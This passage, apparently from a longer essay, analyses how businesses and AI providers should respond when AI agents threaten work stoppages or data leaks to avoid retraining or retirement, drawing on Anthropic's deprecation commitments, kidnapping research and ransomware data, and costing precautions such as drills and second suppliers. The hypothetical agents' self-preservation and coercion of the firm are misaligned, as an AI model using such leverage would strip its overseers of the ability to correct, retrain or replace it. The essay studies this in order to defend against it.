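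Refusing had probably become much cheaper for OpenAI by then. Suppose that retiring GPT-4o in August would have lost OpenAI 50,000 subscribers paying $20 a month, or $1 million a month, while keeping the model available cost $400,000 a month. OpenAI would then do better to keep it. If newer models later satisfied four fifths of those subscribers, retiring GPT-4o would lose only $200,000 a month, less than the cost of keeping it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were building their own versions before the model disappeared, so a substitute was apparently acceptable to some of its most devoted users. By giving in temporarily, OpenAI gained time to develop replacements that made the next refusal easier.

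### Who can grant what?

Users who liked GPT-4o could not keep it in ChatGPT themselves. Similarly, an AI system could not obtain by itself many of the things it might want from a business that uses it.

| Concession | What the payments firm can do | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wider permissions | Grant them on its own systems | Limit them through its terms of service |
| More compute | Pay for more | Decide how much to sell |
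| Continued use | Renew until the model's retirement date | Set that date |
| Keeping the agents' notes | Keep those on its own machines | Keep those in its memory service |
| Preserving the weights | Nothing, unless it has a copy | Promise to preserve them |
| Freedom from retraining | Decline a new version while the old one is available | Promise not to retrain |

The firm wouldn't control the retirement date even if it had its own fine-tuned version. On OpenAI's schedule, fine-tuned versions shut down on the same date as the models underneath them. In October 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5.1 would shut down for developers. If the payments firm promised its agents three more years, the provider could announce an earlier shutdown, and the firm would be unable to keep its promise.

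This division protects the provider from a system that has leverage only over a customer. The agents can cost the payments firm $2 million a day, but the provider risks little more than the firm's fees of $10 million a year. To avoid retraining, the agents would have to get the firm to ask the provider not to retrain them, and a provider with thousands of other customers could refuse. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can grant every concession in the table, so its agents need to pressure only the firm.

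### Anthropic's promises to retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, gives an example of the promises a provider can make. The company committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models in heavy internal use from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also committed to interviewing each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to recording any preferences the model expresses, but it didn't commit to acting on them.

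No model had threatened Anthropic to get these terms, though one reason for them was that some models had misbehaved in shutdown tests. The company also wanted to help users who valued particular models, allow research on old models, and take precautions in case models have experiences that matter morally. Preserving weights costs little, but keeping models available to the public costs much more, and Anthropic says the expense grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

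In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, but it asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and to give more support to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. It did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model. It also says that the model asked for a way to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic is letting it publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review and post the essays but don't edit them. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and employees were fond of it, and it has not promised the same to every model.

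Anthropic's promise to preserve weights covers all these models, whether or not they have behaved well, so making a threat doesn't affect whether a model is covered. The promise makes retirement less of a loss, at least for a system that acts as if it values its weights, which should reduce what the system would gain by resisting. This depends on Anthropic surviving and keeping its word.

### How one concession leads to another

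A concession can make later demands more likely because it shows that the organization gives in. Other systems might learn of the concession from shared notes or messages, and later models could learn of a well-publicized one from their training data.

Suppose the payments firm's agents demand something that costs it $10 million, while refusing would mean a sudden replacement costing the full $35 million. Paying is cheaper if there will never be another demand. But if each payment leads to a further demand of the same size with probability *r*, a firm that always pays spends, on average,

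10 / (1 − *r*) million dollars

That comes to $20 million if *r* is 50 percent and $50 million if it is 80 percent. Refusing at the start is cheaper once *r* exceeds about 71 percent. If each demand is a fifth larger than the one before, the threshold drops to about 60 percent.

There is some evidence from kidnappings that demands escalate once they are met. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), by a RAND researcher who spent decades on hostage cases, describes how guerrillas in Brazil seized the American ambassador in September 1969. The government freed 15 prisoners to get him back, then 40 for the German ambassador the following June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. In Argentina, companies paid to free their executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

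Concessions that nobody demanded can also lead to requests for more. When the post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* reported the company's promise, one reader, building on that promise, asked why Anthropic couldn't also keep the old models running, since using one once a month would take hardly any compute.

Instead of refusing now or paying forever, the payments firm could pay $10 million once and prepare a replacement while the agents are still working, so that the move costs only $5 million. The total of $15 million is much less than $35 million. This resembles what happened with GPT-4o, although OpenAI may not have planned it that way.

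### Should an organization ever give in?

The case for never conceding is that a system has no reason to make a demand that can't succeed. Supporters can cite research on terrorist kidnappings. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared groups of countries that conceded more or less often, and estimated that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) found that past concessions did more to generate later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

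Other researchers doubt that refusal deters kidnappers. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* finds no clear evidence that the US government's refusal to pay makes Americans safer from kidnapping, and strong evidence that hostages fare worse under it. According to Jenkins, about eight in ten European Union hostages held by jihadist groups between 2001 and 2016 went free, compared with one in four Americans. Hostility toward the United States may explain some of that difference. The data on deterrence are also limited, since terrorists kidnapped only about eight Americans a year between 1970 and 2016, and many kidnappers seem to have seized whichever foreigners were nearby.

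Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not have heard of a no-concession policy, may not believe it, or may not care about it because they want publicity more than money. An AI provider can at least make sure its models know the policy by including it in their training or instructions. Getting them to believe it may be as hard as getting them to believe an offer of a deal. The policy also won't deter a system that refuses tasks without considering what it would gain by refusing.

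In Jenkins's view, catching kidnappers and breaking up their organizations did the most to reduce kidnappings. If the same holds for AI systems, a firm will deter more demands by being able to detect, retrain and replace a misaligned system than by announcing that it never negotiates.

Ransomware is a closer comparison for a business. Attackers lock a company's files, which resembles a stoppage, or steal them and threaten to publish them, which is a threat of harm. The share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 percent in 2022 to 28 percent in 2025, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis reported in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Yet attacks rose by half in 2025, and the median payment more than quadrupled to about $60,000. Widespread refusal hasn't discouraged attackers so far, though there might have been more attacks if more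 victims had paid.

Paying for silence has a particularly poor record. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they discovered that it had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a similar case from June 2026 involving the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid the attackers to delete stolen customer records, but a second gang turned out to have samples. Of the Coveware clients who were threatened with publication of stolen data but had no files locked, only 15 percent paid in the second quarter of 2026.

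An AI agent that had copied the payments firm's card numbers could make the same worthless promise not to leak them, so the firm has strong reason never to make concessions to prevent a leak. A concession to end a work stoppage is less likely to be futile, because the firm can withdraw it if the agents stop working again.

A firm that refuses also bears all the losses from refusing, while much of the benefit goes to other potential victims. In TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward*, Guy Segal of the security company Sygnia calls never paying ransoms "a privilege that governments can afford". A small business may not survive the disruption. This imbalance between losses and benefits is one reason to consider legal bans on ransom payments. The UK Home Office has proposed a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and North Carolina already has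 one for its public sector. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, a North Carolina official says the law takes the decision "off the table". But Jen Ellis, who co-chairs the Ransomware Task Force, doubts that small, separate bans will change much, according to Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges*.

A strict policy of refusing concessions makes more sense for AI providers than for their customers. One payments firm's refusal will hardly affect how a model behaves toward thousands of other businesses. The provider deals with every copy of the model and with its successors, so it would get much more of the benefit of deterrence. It also has more to lose if its systems come to expect concessions.

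The policy should apply to threats but still allow requests. If a provider treats every expressed preference as a demand, a system has more reason to hide what it wants or act in secret. Anthropic's interviews and the offers of payment for honest help in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* give models ways to ask for or earn something without making a threat.

### What each precaution removes

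An organization can also reduce leverage before anyone makes a demand. Suppose every AI system refused to work, and the payments firm needed 100 days and $10 million to hire engineers and restore its service. The delay would cost another $200 million, so the firm should concede at most $210 million to all the systems together, assuming the firm is worth that much. The table compares this with the $35 million ceiling for a single system.

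| Precaution | Ceiling if one system refuses | Ceiling if every AI system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35 million | $210 million |
| Documentation and drills cut the move to 4 days | $13 million | $210 million |
| A second supplier can take over in a day for $1 million | $3 million | $210 million |
| Engineers and simple fallbacks cut the daily loss to $400,000 | $11 million | $50 million |
| A second supplier, engineers and fallbacks | $1.4 million | $50 million |

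Documentation helps only if another system can use it. In a replacement drill, a rival model maintains the service for a weekend using only the written explanations, which exposes anything the incumbent left out. Drills also give managers a measured estimate of what switching systems would disrupt, so they have less reason to postpone a switch out of fear. But drills will cause some faults, and writing explanations slows ordinary work. If four drills a year cost $800,000 and lower the ceiling by $22 million, they pay for themselves when the yearly chance of suddenly losing the system is above about 3.6 percent. That chance includes provider outages and contract disputes as well as refusals.

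A second supplier further reduces a single system's leverage, especially if that supplier already handles a tenth of the work and can start more copies of its model. The firm then needs another contract, another security review and staff time to learn the second model's mistakes. A second system also gains access to customer data, so two systems could threaten to leak it. None of the precautions in the table does much about threats of harm.

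If every AI system refuses, the firm needs people or ordinary software to fall back on, because a second supplier or a drill with another AI system won't help. Five engineers might cost $1.5 million a year, and they would have to do some of the maintenance themselves to stay in practice, even though the agents would do it faster. Their knowledge would also give them some leverage, so the firm should document their work too. Simple software fallbacks include a script that renews security certificates and an older version of the service that rarely needs changes. The firm has to test that version regularly and keep it compatible with the card networks for as long as it wants to rely on it.

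Using models from different developers makes the higher ceiling in the table less likely to apply, though it doesn't change either ceiling. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated when essential institutions rely on shared models. Suppose the incumbent refuses, and there is a 90 percent chance that the second system also refuses because it comes from the same model family. A firm with no engineers then faces an average loss of 0.9 × 210 + 0.1 × 3 = $189 million. If the second system comes from a different developer and has only a 20 percent chance of refusing, the average loss is 0.2 × 210 + 0.8 × 3 = $44 million.

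The percentages are only illustrative. A second contract for essentially the same model would still help if the first provider had an outage or raised its prices, and a single model family is cheaper to run. With several families, the firm may have to use a weaker model for some tasks and test its oversight on each family. It would also need to test whether a second model keeps working in the situations where the first one refused.
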